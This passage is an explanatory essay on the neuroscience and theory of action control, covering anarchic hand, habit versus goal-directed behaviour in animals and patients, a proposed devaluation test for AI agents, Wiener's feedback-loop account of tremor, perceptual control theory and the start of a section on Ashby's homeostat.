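Della Sala extends this account to utilization behaviour, which would result from damage to both supplementary motor areas. The man with the apple had such damage, which might also explain why he was not troubled by what he did, since neither half of his brain could supply an intention that conflicted with the action. But Lhermitte had found utilization behaviour after damage to one frontal lobe as well as both, and had placed the crucial damage lower in the frontal lobes. In a later review, Archibald and colleagues pointed to the inner frontal lobes and their connections with the basal ganglia, most often involving the cingulate cortex, the caudate nucleus and parts of the thalamus. Damage to any of these three areas can also make a person inert.

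The two explanations of anarchic hand can both be true, and the most detailed recent cases provide some support for both. In *Anarchy in the brain*, Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024) followed three right-handed patients with anarchic left hands.

- AA, aged 78, reported that his left hand grasped people and objects without letting go and tended to copy his right hand.
- BG, aged 71, complained that her left hand blocked her right one and sometimes wandered in the air as if looking for something.
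- VR, aged 47, found her left hand going into a doctor's coat pocket, and used her right hand to prise objects out of it.

Two months after the damage, all three grasped things involuntarily, had trouble coordinating their hands and performing movements in sequence, and had an arm that rose by itself. The arm's rising had no apparent goal. The symptoms changed separately over time. By seven months AA no longer grasped things involuntarily, but his arm still rose and his left hand still mirrored his right. None of the three showed utilization behaviour at any assessment.

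The three patients' damaged areas of grey matter, which contains the brain's cell bodies, did not overlap. But the patients shared a set of disconnections in the white matter, the fibres that link one area to another. These affected the corpus callosum, as the older explanation requires, and also long tracts within one half of the brain and the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord. A study of three patients cannot show which of these disconnections matters, or how many people have the same ones without having an anarchic hand. Because all three had an anarchic left hand, their cases do not help explain anarchic right hands.

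Brain scans have not settled the matter either. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (*Alien Hand Syndrome*, 2010) scanned one patient with a degenerative brain disease while the affected hand moved. Wanted and unwanted movements involved similar motor areas, but the right inferior frontal gyrus, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, was active only during unwanted ones. This activity might have helped produce the movements or reflected an attempt to stop them. *Alien limb syndrome* (2020) reports that, in a group of patients with the same disease, the condition's severity was related to changes just in front of the supplementary motor area, which fits Della Sala's account better. However, *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* (2021) concludes that the few scanning studies contradict one another and notes that they recorded very different movements, from responses to touch to writhing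 fingers.

### Two networks and a disputed method

Damage to many different parts of the brain can cause either failure. Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, asked whether these sites belong to common networks. They collected published scans of 28 strokes that had caused akinetic mutism or abulia, and 50 that had caused what they called alien limb, meaning movements for which the patient denied responsibility. Most writers who distinguish alien limb from anarchic hand would use the second term for these movements.

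The researchers used lesion network mapping, which does not require scans of the patients' brain activity. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find all the regions whose activity was correlated with activity at the lesion site. Finally, they overlaid the resulting maps to see which regions appeared in most of them.

All 28 lesions that caused akinetic mutism or abulia were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, although only 21% were in it. This connection was stronger than in 25 lesions that had weakened one side of the body without removing the wish to move. Of the 50 lesions that caused alien limb, 45 were connected to the precuneus, a region on the inner surface towards the back of the brain. That connection was stronger than in 39 lesions that had caused hemichorea, in which people make involuntary movements but still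 feel responsible for them.

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that lesion network mapping gives nearly the same map for almost any condition, as The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reported. Every lesion's map comes from the same reference scans of healthy people, so the more lesions researchers combine, the more the resulting map resembles the general wiring of a healthy brain. Randomly placed lesions also produced essentially the same map.

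The anterior cingulate is one of the regions that turned up repeatedly, including for psychosis, migraine and insomnia, so its link to inertia is less informative than it first seemed. The precuneus result may be safer. Darby and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and argued that the spot they found there has relatively few connections to the rest of the brain.

Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and was one of Darby's co-authors, replied with Shan Siddiqi that the critics had left out a necessary step, comparing each condition with others. Darby and colleagues did make such comparisons. But van den Heuvel told Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, that extra testing cannot repair a method that draws every network from a single set of reference data. František Váša, a neuroscientist on neither side, took an intermediate view because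 the critics had not ruled out that the maps contain some information about particular conditions.

A stricter version of the method supports Váša's view. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their sizes and shapes. They kept only the regions that the real lesions shared more often than the random ones did. Networks for visual problems, amnesia and stuttering survived this test, but nothing survived for migraine. They used alien limb lesions only as part of a mixture of ten conditions and did not include akinetic mutism, so they did not retest either of Darby's networks. The amnesia network that survived included part of the anterior cingulate, which is another reason to doubt that a connection to that region is specific to the will to act.

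Even if both networks are real, this is not yet a convincing double dissociation. Darby and colleagues compared each group of patients with its own controls, and they relied on case reports that did not rate symptoms in a standard way. A patient who barely moves or speaks has little opportunity to show an anarchic hand or complain about one. The selection rule for akinetic mutism and abulia is also puzzling, because it requires patients to move or speak spontaneously but not move on command. This is the reverse of the professor's condition, though it may be a wording error. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between a lack of motivation, a failure to choose a movement and a failure to start it.

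The individual cases support a more modest conclusion, that people can lose the ability to start acting on a goal while still keeping other actions from intruding, and that the reverse can also happen. The professor had hardly any intentions of his own but no reported trouble with unwanted actions, while Mrs GP had plenty of intentions and a hand that acted against them.

These two abilities may still depend on overlapping systems. VR, who had to prise objects out of her own left hand, was also mute at first. Della Sala's account suggests how one injury could cause both problems, because a person whose intentions trigger too little action would fall silent, and nearby objects would easily trigger unwanted actions. It does not explain why objects so rarely triggered such actions in the professor. To find out how independent the two failures are, researchers would have to rate the same patients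 on both self-started and unwanted actions, and again as they recover.

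## Animals and people who keep working for a worthless reward

The man who ate the examiner's apple may have acted out of something like habit, but it is hard to tell just by watching, because a habit and an action chosen for its outcome look the same as long as the outcome stays desirable. Outcome devaluation distinguishes them by making the outcome worthless.

Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early experiment of this kind by the psychologist Christopher Adams. It had three steps.

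1. Training. Animals learned to press a lever for food.
2. Devaluation. Adams paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals had an aversion to it. Many later experimenters have simply let animals eat their fill of the food.
3. Test. The animals went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and Adams measured how much they pressed.

Once the reward was worthless, animals that had trained only until they could do the task pressed less, while those that had trained long past that point kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistence a habit, meaning that a cue triggers the action regardless of what its outcome is now worth.

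### Why the lever delivers nothing

Theories of reinforcement learning make the distinction more exact. A *model-free* learner stores a single value *V* for each action, and after each attempt it moves that value towards the reward *r* that followed:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. A *model-based* learner remembers which outcome each action leads to and works out the action's value when it chooses, like the agent that stops using its kettle once it no longer wants tea. Many researchers attribute habits to model-free learning and goal-directed action to model-based learning.

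Suppose a food pellet is worth 10, and both learners have come to value pressing the lever at 10. Nausea then makes the pellet worth 0. The model-based learner predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, values the pellet at 0 and stops. The model-free learner has not pressed the lever since then, so its stored value for pressing is still 10 and it keeps pressing.

If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, the model-free learner would soon find that pressing had lost its value. With α at 0.2, its stored value would fall to 8, 6.4 and 5.12 over three presses, and it would start to look goal-directed without having predicted anything. When the lever delivers nothing, the stored value falls just as fast, whether or not the food has been devalued. So if animals press less for a devalued food than for one they still want, the difference must come from what they knew before the test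 began.

### Mice with damaged premotor cortex

The schedule of rewards, like overtraining, can produce a habit. On a *ratio* schedule, the lever delivers a reward after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval* schedule, it delivers a reward on the first press after a certain time, so extra presses earn almost nothing. Interval schedules tend to produce habits even without long training.

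In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, Gremel and Costa (2013) trained the same mice on both schedules. They first destroyed cells in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain in seven mice, using a toxin that spares fibres passing through. Six others had a sham operation without the toxin. Each mouse then trained daily in two chambers with different walls, pressing the same lever for the same food. In one chamber the lever eventually delivered food after an average of 20 presses, and in the other it did so for the first press after an average of 60 seconds.

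The test took two days. On one day, each mouse had an hour to eat as much as it liked of the food it had been earning. On the other, it had an hour with a different food, which would fill it up without making the first one less appealing. After each meal, it spent five minutes in each chamber, where pressing the lever delivered nothing.

Intact mice pressed less for the devalued food in the ratio chamber but not in the interval chamber, so the same animal was goal-directed in one and habitual in the other. The mice with lesions did not press less in either chamber, though they had learned to press as well as the intact mice and had earned about as many rewards. Their appetite was also normal. In the free meals they ate an average of 0.60 grams of pellets, compared with 0.52 for the intact mice, and 0.95 grams of sugar solution, compared with 0.82.

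The lesions might only have stopped the mice from telling the two chambers apart, so Gremel and Costa trained separate groups on one schedule each. Again, only the intact mice on the ratio schedule cut back. In the first experiment they had analysed each group on its own, but an effect that is reliable in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. This time they compared the groups directly and found a difference, though only four of the ratio-trained mice had lesions.

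The mice could still press a lever, and they could still get tired of a food. They may have forgotten, or never learned, that pressing produced that particular food, or they may have known this but not acted on it. The test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Opposite lesions in rats

A companion to the devaluation test changes how much an action helps to get an outcome, rather than how much the outcome is worth. In a 1998 study, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. If one food then starts to arrive for free, working for it gains the rat little, so a goal-directed rat does less of the action that used to earn it.

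*Contingency degradation*, which weakens the link between an action and its outcome, helps to check whether a lesion has affected goal-directed action in general. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005), rats pressed two levers for two different outcomes. Some had damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that corresponds to the caudate nucleus in people. These rats did not adjust their pressing when an outcome lost value or when its link to the action weakened.

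Damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the human putamen, has the opposite effect. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules, which normally make lever pressing habitual. Rats with dorsolateral lesions remained goal-directed.

General damage probably does not explain both results, because it is unlikely to make a rat more responsive to its outcomes than a healthy rat is.

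The role of the frontal lobes is less clear. Balleine and Dickinson's lesion experiments suggested that goal-directed action requires the prelimbic cortex, and other studies suggested that habits require the nearby infralimbic cortex. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, call the evidence for this contrast contentious and note that the corresponding human areas are uncertain.

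It also looks doubtful that control simply shifts from the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum as a habit forms. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, recorded from both areas while rats performed a task designed to produce habits. Activity in the two areas differed early in training, but after more than eight weeks it was similar, and the dorsomedial striatum was still active. It isn't certain how habitual these rats were, though, because on average they pressed less for the devalued food, and with only eight or nine rats in each group the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

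### Patients who choose food they no longer want

In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017) gave the test to six patients with lesions of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Manohar and Akam (2017) describe the procedure in a commentary, *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*. Participants pressed one key to get a sweet food from a vending machine and another to get a savoury one. They then ate as much as they could of one of the foods and went back to the keys, knowing they would have to eat whatever they obtained.

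After the meal, healthy people and patients with damage to the temporal lobes chose the food they had eaten their fill of less often. The six patients chose it as often as before, although they had learned the keys normally and, like the others, now rated the food as less desirable. Like the people who broke a rule they could recite, they could report what mattered for the choice but did not act on it.

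Manohar and Akam found the design flawed because the machines still delivered food capsules during the final test, although nobody ate them until later. A healthy person could have switched keys after seeing an unwanted capsule arrive, as a model-free learner would. So the patients may have had trouble changing any learned response, which would fit earlier evidence that such patients struggle when the rewarded choice in a task switches. Manohar and Akam suggest withholding the food until after the test and adding a control in which one key stops working.

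Damage in this area does not make people more persistent in general. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), 23 people with lesions in various parts of the brain had to decide when to abandon one goal for another. Healthy people tend to stick with a goal for too long, and patients with ventromedial damage did this less. The two results could both occur if such damage weakens the influence of a current goal on behaviour, making people quicker to give up the goal and also more likely to fall back on pressing a familiar key. Giving the same patients both tasks would test this explanation.

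### Too little goal or too much habit

A rat that presses for worthless food may have a weak goal-directed system, or a normal one overridden by an unusually strong habit. Outcome devaluation cannot distinguish between these cases because it gives a single score for the balance between goal-directed control and habit. The difference matters for working out what has broken or how to repair it.

The most debated example is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat actions such as hand-washing even when it damages their skin. The traditional view is that compulsions are goal-directed, and that the person washes to prevent some feared harm. Gillan and Robbins argue instead that many patients understand that washing does more harm than good, but cannot act on that understanding.

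In one experiment, patients and healthy people learned which responses to pictures earned points, and then heard that some outcomes had become worthless. The patients responded for the worthless outcomes more often than the healthy people did. They knew which response went with which picture but knew less about which outcome each response earned, and those who knew least did worst. This suggests a weak goal-directed system, because a person without that knowledge can't work out which responses to drop.

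Another experiment seems to support habit as the explanation. Participants pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. After brief training, patients ignored the signal for the disconnected wrist as well as healthy people did. After much more training, patients pressed the unnecessary pedal more than healthy people did. They did not expect a shock any more than healthy people did, which counts against the idea that they were still trying to prevent one.

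A third experiment ruled out habits by having people choose between gambles that they never repeated. Healthy people compare what each gamble might bring to avoid regret, and patients did this less. Gillan and Robbins take this as evidence of a fault in goal-directed choice that doesn't depend on habits. The evidence is fairly weak, because the patients followed the gambles' expected value as closely as anyone else, and choosing by expected value is the standard model of pursuing a goal.

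### Five attempts to create a habit

If strong habits make people keep working for a devalued reward, long training should have this effect in healthy people, as it does in rats. In one study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that people who had practised for three days kept working for a snack they were full of, while those who had practised for one day did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce the same effect, with 304 participants in all.

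- In two experiments people pressed pedals to avoid shocks or loud noises. The longest training gave them 33 trials with each signal in one experiment and 96 in the other, compared with 2 and 4 for the briefly trained groups.
- In another they earned coins by responding to symbols, some of which they saw 32 times and others 160 times, until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless.
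- The last two repeated Tricomi's experiment. In New York, the one-day group pressed an average of 1,897 times and the three-day group 8,642 times. In Amsterdam, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407.

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% on average and to the dangerous one by 2%, and the amount of training made no clear difference. But the evidence for no effect is only moderate. The data from the last three experiments were about four times as likely if longer training had no effect as if it had one, and the data from the two avoidance experiments gave little evidence either way.

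De Wit and colleagues, including Claire Gillan, conclude that these tests mostly measure goal-directed control. If so, the OCD patients in the shock experiment may have formed the same habits as everyone else but lacked the control to override them. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a test that misses the weak habits students form in three days might still detect much stronger ones in patients.

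More recent experiments have succeeded where these five failed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game, and longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responding within about an hour, though the experimenters had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and 30% in another. The experimenters have not yet compared the task with other tests of habit or with habits in daily life. Overtraining can produce insensitivity in healthy people, and excess habit remains a possible explanation for insensitivity in patients.

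Model-free learning has turned out to be a poor proxy for habit in people. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that used a separate decision task to estimate how much each person relied on each kind of learning. Model-based learning predicted flexible behaviour after devaluation, which fits the theory, but model-free learning did not predict behaviour after devaluation. In the phone game, people who relied more on model-free learning were *more* goal-directed, and model-based learning was unrelated to goal-directed behaviour.

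### A proposed test for AI agents

A trained AI system can be compared with an exact copy from before it was changed, which is impossible with a patient. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose using such a copy in a devaluation test on an AI agent, but they have not run the test.

Two identical copies of the agent would learn by trial and error which responses to which cues earn rewards, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. The final test would give no feedback, for the same reason that the rat's lever delivers nothing. If the agent kept responding for the worthless outcome, three further results would help explain why.

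| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little or none | Impaired | The agent still responds for the worthless outcome |
| Excess habit | The agent becomes insensitive only after long training | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

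Language models may have a capacity for goal-directed behavior that could be lost. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, showed signs of model-based planning in a choice task presented as text. But a language model has also been trained on text about habits, and could act habitually because that is how such text usually continues. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem with a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less so after a relaxation text. When they asked three models from other developers what a *person* would score after reading the same texts, the models predicted both the rise and the fall. GPT-4's answers therefore can't show whether it was in anything like an anxious state or was continuing the text in the expected way.

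Their standard requires that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people can explain it, and that one theory of that process fits the change better than rival theories do. Several controls help establish the first two.

The baseline is an identical copy that did not go through the same history. Models choose partly at random, so the comparison has to cover many runs. In an earlier experiment, Schulz made sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs.

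A *told copy* reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If it also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, reading alone can produce the effect, and the experiment has not shown that training did anything more. If it behaves normally, training probably did do more, as long as the copy can use such a description on another task.

To check for *general damage*, experimenters test whether the agent can still do unrelated tasks. An agent that keeps working for a devalued reward and also fails at arithmetic may be impaired in general. Experimenters who remove parts of a language model can also check for this by removing equally large parts at random and comparing the effects.

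Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy. No study of a machine trained on text used a told copy or a forecast by other models to test whether the training text could explain the result. In 13 studies, the data supported some explanation other than a process shared with people. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against rival theories, but none of those tests was conclusive. Two language models rated the studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of them, but no human coder has checked the ratings. One of the 43 studies is Schulz's own experiment, which had no told copy.

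The devaluation test may be hard to carry out in full. Text about habits describes what excess habit looks like, so other models might predict the first two results in the table without any experiment. Silencing a pathway avoids this problem because the agent receives the same input before and after. But the experimenters would have to find separate goal-directed and habitual components, and current models rarely have parts that can be separated so clearly.

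A devaluation test, a comparison with a copy saved before the change, and a check for general damage would be enough to detect whether an AI agent has stopped acting for the sake of the outcome. None of these requires showing that the agent resembles a patient with OCD or finding a habit pathway inside the model.

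## Feedback loops that overshoot, lose their signal or work against each other

A person can value the right outcome, choose the right action and start it, and still fail because their corrections along the way go wrong. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes two such patients. One can move his legs when told to, but he walks with his eyes on the ground, starts each step with a kick, and cannot stand up blindfolded. The other seems healthy while sitting still, but when he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then past it again on the way back, until it is swinging violently. If he tries to drink a glass of water, he spills it all before it reaches his mouth.

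Both men have strong muscles. The man who watches his legs has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensation, so he can't feel where his legs are. The man who misses the cigarette can feel his arm normally, but he has damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. His tremor, called *purpose tremor*, appears only when he tries to do something. By contrast, the tremor of Parkinson's disease is typically worst at rest and often eases during a task, and Wiener notes that some surgeons with Parkinson's operate quite well.

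### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. They knew that a ship's steering engine can overshoot, correct too hard, and overshoot further the other way until it breaks down. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people do this when they reach for something, and he named purpose tremor. Their comparison is more credible because they predicted the symptom from engineering before they knew it existed, but the resemblance does not prove that the patient and the steering engine have the same fault.

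*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, even though an engineer builds it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that a system controls by negative feedback, as a thermostat does. Scientists had distrusted teleology because it seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect. Negative feedback avoids this problem because the system responds to a present error signal.

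Fast actions fit the definition less well. A frog's strike at a fly ends before visual feedback could correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful but without feedback, though they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback at some time. They treated prediction as a more advanced form of feedback, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be.

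### How gain and delay make a loop overshoot

The gain of a feedback loop is how strongly it responds to a given error. If *x* is the error and *k* is the gain, a simple loop removes a fraction *k* of the error at each step:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the loop settles if *k* is between 0 and 2. Below 1, the error shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2, the loop overshoots, but by less each time. Now suppose that news of the error arrives one step late:

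*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*−1)

This loop settles only if *k* is between 0 and 1. If the gain is 1.2 and the error has been 10 for the last two steps, the two loops behave as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error with delay | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

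The loop starts to fail at step 2. The error is already down to −2, but the delayed loop is still responding to the old error of 10, so it subtracts another 12. The reference value never changes, but the loop's corrections keep growing and move the system further from it.

A longer delay requires a lower gain for the system to settle. With a two-step delay, the limit falls to about 0.62, so a gain of 0.8 produces growing swings, although it settles with a one-step delay. Either too much gain or too much delay could therefore cause a tremor. Wiener's mathematics allows for both, but he and Bigelow had "excessive feedback" in mind when they asked Rosenblueth their question, and Wiener suggested that the cerebellum adjusts how strongly the muscles respond to what the body senses.

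A feedback loop that loses its signal can keep pushing a leg after it has passed its target. If the leg should be at position 20 but the signal stays at 0 wherever the leg is, the error stays at 20. The man with tabes dorsalis compensates with his eyes, so he falls when blindfolded.

### Too much gain or too little prediction

In *Central Neural Mechanisms Contributing to Cerebellar Tremor Produced by Limb Perturbations*, Vilis and Hore (1980) tested how limb control fails when part of the cerebellum is cooled. They used probes in three monkeys to cool two of the clusters of cells that carry the cerebellum's output, and the effect wore off when the cells warmed up. The monkeys had learned to hold a handle inside a target zone. At random moments a motor jerked the handle, and if it left the zone, the monkeys had 200 milliseconds to bring it back for a reward.

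With the cerebellum at normal temperature, the arm usually came back smoothly or with one or two small swings. Cooling produced more and larger swings, and slowed them from 6–8 per second to 3–5. The slowing suggests that cooling lengthened the delay, because in the delayed loop above, a longer delay makes the swings slower, while a higher gain makes them slightly faster.

The muscle recordings also suggested a delay. To stop the returning arm on target, the opposing muscle has to brake it. This muscle normally started braking 70–100 milliseconds after the jerk, at about the time the arm's return began to stretch it. During cooling it started late, so the arm overshot, and then it stayed active too long and threw the arm back the other way. Vilis and Hore also recorded 24 cells in the motor cortex whose activity closely followed that of one of the two muscles. These cells normally became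 active before the braking muscle began to stretch. In 17 of them, cooling delayed this activity until after the stretch had begun.

The early reflexes that bring the arm back hardly changed. In earlier work, Vilis and Hore had also found no link between the size of these reflexes and the tendency to oscillate. They therefore rejected excess gain as the cause and proposed that the cerebellum normally supplies a prediction of when to brake. Without that prediction, the motor cortex can respond only after it receives signals from the stretched muscle.

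The arithmetic shows how losing a prediction could cause a tremor without any change in gain. At step 1, the delayed loop receives the old error of 10, but it has already sent a correction of 12. If it keeps a record of that correction, it can subtract 12 from 10 and respond to the current error of −2, exactly as the loop without a delay does. If it loses the record, the same gain of 1.2 makes the error swing back and forth by growing amounts.

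The monkey experiment has limits. The tremor followed a jerk to the arm rather than a voluntary reach, and it became marked only after some weeks of experiments. Other researchers had reported that animals with cerebellar damage could still have tremor after losing sensation from the limb, or after damage to the main tract from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. Vilis and Hore replied that the nervous system contains many loops, any of which might become unstable. This is plausible, but it makes their explanation harder to refute.

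In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (Zimmet, Cao and colleagues, 2020), 11 patients with cerebellar damage and 11 healthy people followed an unpredictable dot by bending one elbow. The patients' feedback gain matched that of the healthy people, but they lagged further behind. A model reproduced this difference when it included a predictor for healthy people but not for patients. The researchers then used the acceleration of each patient's hand to adjust the cursor that showed the hand's position. This made up for some of the delay, and the patients reached their targets more accurately. This result is the most persuasive because changing only the timing of the signal partly repaired the movement.

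Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, repeated the comparison with freer arm movements in virtual reality. The 17 patients had a longer feedback delay than the 18 healthy people (144 milliseconds compared with 123) and a lower gain (1.0 compared with 1.3). In simulations, giving patients the healthy gain made tracking slightly worse, so the patients may have lowered their gain to stay stable. Wiener seems to have been right that purpose tremor comes from an unstable loop, but the cause is probably not the excess gain he suspected.

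### Two loops that share one variable

Two feedback loops can each work correctly and still fail together. For example, a room might have two climate-control units that can each heat or cool, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 24. At every step, each unit adds 0.1 times its error to its current output, which makes it an integrating controller. The room's temperature is the outside temperature, 22 degrees, plus the two outputs.

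If two units control the temperature of the same room, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 24, they can end up working against each other. When the room is at 22, it is 2 degrees above the first unit's setting and 2 degrees below the second's, so the first adds 0.2 degrees of cooling and the second adds 0.2 degrees of heating. The changes cancel, so the same thing happens at the next step. After 50 steps, one unit is cooling the room by 10 degrees and the other is heating it by 10 degrees, but the room is still at 22, as it would be with both units off.

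The heating and cooling units keep working against each other until one reaches its limit, or saturates. If the cooling unit can lower the temperature by at most 10 degrees and the heating unit has power to spare, the heating unit brings the room to 24. This happens because the heating unit is stronger, whether or not people prefer its setting. If both units have a limit of 10 degrees, neither controls the temperature, which varies with the weather between 20 and 24.

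Better controllers make this worse because their gain is higher. With a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the units reach the 10-degree limit in 17 steps instead of 50. *Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction* (2023) points out that agents can cooperate simply by sharing a reference, and can split the effort without communicating, provided among other things that each can observe the goal and that their combined actions are sufficient. Their combined gain also has to be low enough. Two loops with a gain of 1.2 and the same reference would each settle alone, but together they have a gain of 2.4, and every correction overshoots by more than the last.

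### Perceptual control theory and its critics

Conflict of this kind is central to *perceptual control theory*, which William Powers set out in a 1973 book. The theory holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values, using a hierarchy of feedback loops in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. For example, a reflex makes people let go of hot things, but a person who doesn't want to drop a hot cup of tea can raise the heat that the reflex tolerates.

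*Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes Powers as calling conflict the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage, and the most common. He wrote that conflict takes parts of the brain out of action "as effectively as if they had been cut out with a knife". He based this view on what conflict would mean in his model, not on findings in patients.

He is only partly right about the room. Once both units have saturated, they have no net effect on its temperature while the weather stays between 20 and 24 degrees. Before they saturate, they still control the temperature together. If the weather turns cold, they bring the room back to 22, and someone watching only the thermometer would think it had one healthy unit set to 22.

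This creates a difficulty for the theory's main experimental method. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) recommends finding out what an organism is trying to control by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the organism resists. For example, a man carrying a sofa indoors will refuse help if he wants the exercise but accept it if he wants the sofa indoors. When Yin raised the number of lever presses that six hungry rats needed for a food pellet from 5 to 20, the rats pressed faster and kept their rate of food fairly constant, so Yin concluded that they were controlling this rate. In the room, the same test would identify a goal of 22 degrees, which neither unit has. A tester would also have to measure the units' outputs to discover the conflict.

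*Conflict and Control* (Marken, 1992), a mailing-list post, describes an experiment in which a person used a mouse to hold a cursor on target while the computer kept pushing it away. Marken varied how independently the mouse's two directions of movement affected the cursor. When they had nearly the same effect, controlling the cursor's vertical position interfered with controlling its horizontal position, and control became poor. A model with two high-gain loops did equally badly, although nothing was wrong with either loop. Without the pushes, both the person and the model did well. Marken concluded that near-conflict between good controllers can look just like one weak controller, though the two problems need different remedies. The experiment was small and informal, but the model alone is enough to demonstrate the effect.

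Supporters have extended the theory to mental distress. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* explains distress and recovery in therapy in terms of hierarchies, conflict and *reorganisation*, in which persistent error causes random changes in the control systems until the error falls. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby had earlier built the homeostat, a machine based on a similar principle. Decision theorists model a divided agent as a committee of subagents. Computer models can show that conflict could produce distress and that reorganisation could relieve it, but not that this happens in patients.

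A common objection to the theory is that animals can still move after losing sensation from a limb. In IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, a collection of mailing-list posts by the theory's supporters, Powers replies that the theory allows for this, because the reference signal still reaches the muscles. It predicts exaggerated, unstable movement at first, then partial recovery as the animal relies on other senses and lowers its gain. The kick in the gait of Wiener's patient fits this prediction, although a single symptom is weak evidence.

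The other objection is that feedback is too slow to guide fast movements. Powers answered that loops through the spinal cord take only about 10 milliseconds, and that a loop with a delay can be stable if it filters its signals properly. Both points are sound, but in Cao and colleagues' experiment, visual feedback took 123 milliseconds in healthy people. Patients who seem to have made their loops more stable by lowering the gain still track a target worse than healthy people do.

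Most researchers think the brain copes with delay by predicting. Kakei, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control*, put sensory delays at tens to hundreds of milliseconds and describe the cerebellum as predicting the state of the body. Yin rejects such models because they would require the brain to calculate masses, moments of inertia and muscle properties in real time. But prediction can require much less calculation. Vilis and Hore suggest that the cerebellum might estimate a limb's future position from its current speed, or learn from practice when to brake.

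The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Yin accepts that animals learn to act before a disturbance arrives. His example is blinking at a sound that regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye. He attributes the early blink to a signal from the interpositus nucleus of the cerebellum, one of the two clusters that Vilis and Hore cooled.

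## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that finds stability again after rewiring

An autopilot keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to counter any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the same feedback loop makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, used this example to explain what was new about a machine he had built, the homeostat. A homeostat connected backwards would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed a set limit, the machine would start changing its own connections, stopping only when it reached a set that brought the plane back to level.

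### Four magnets and a random search

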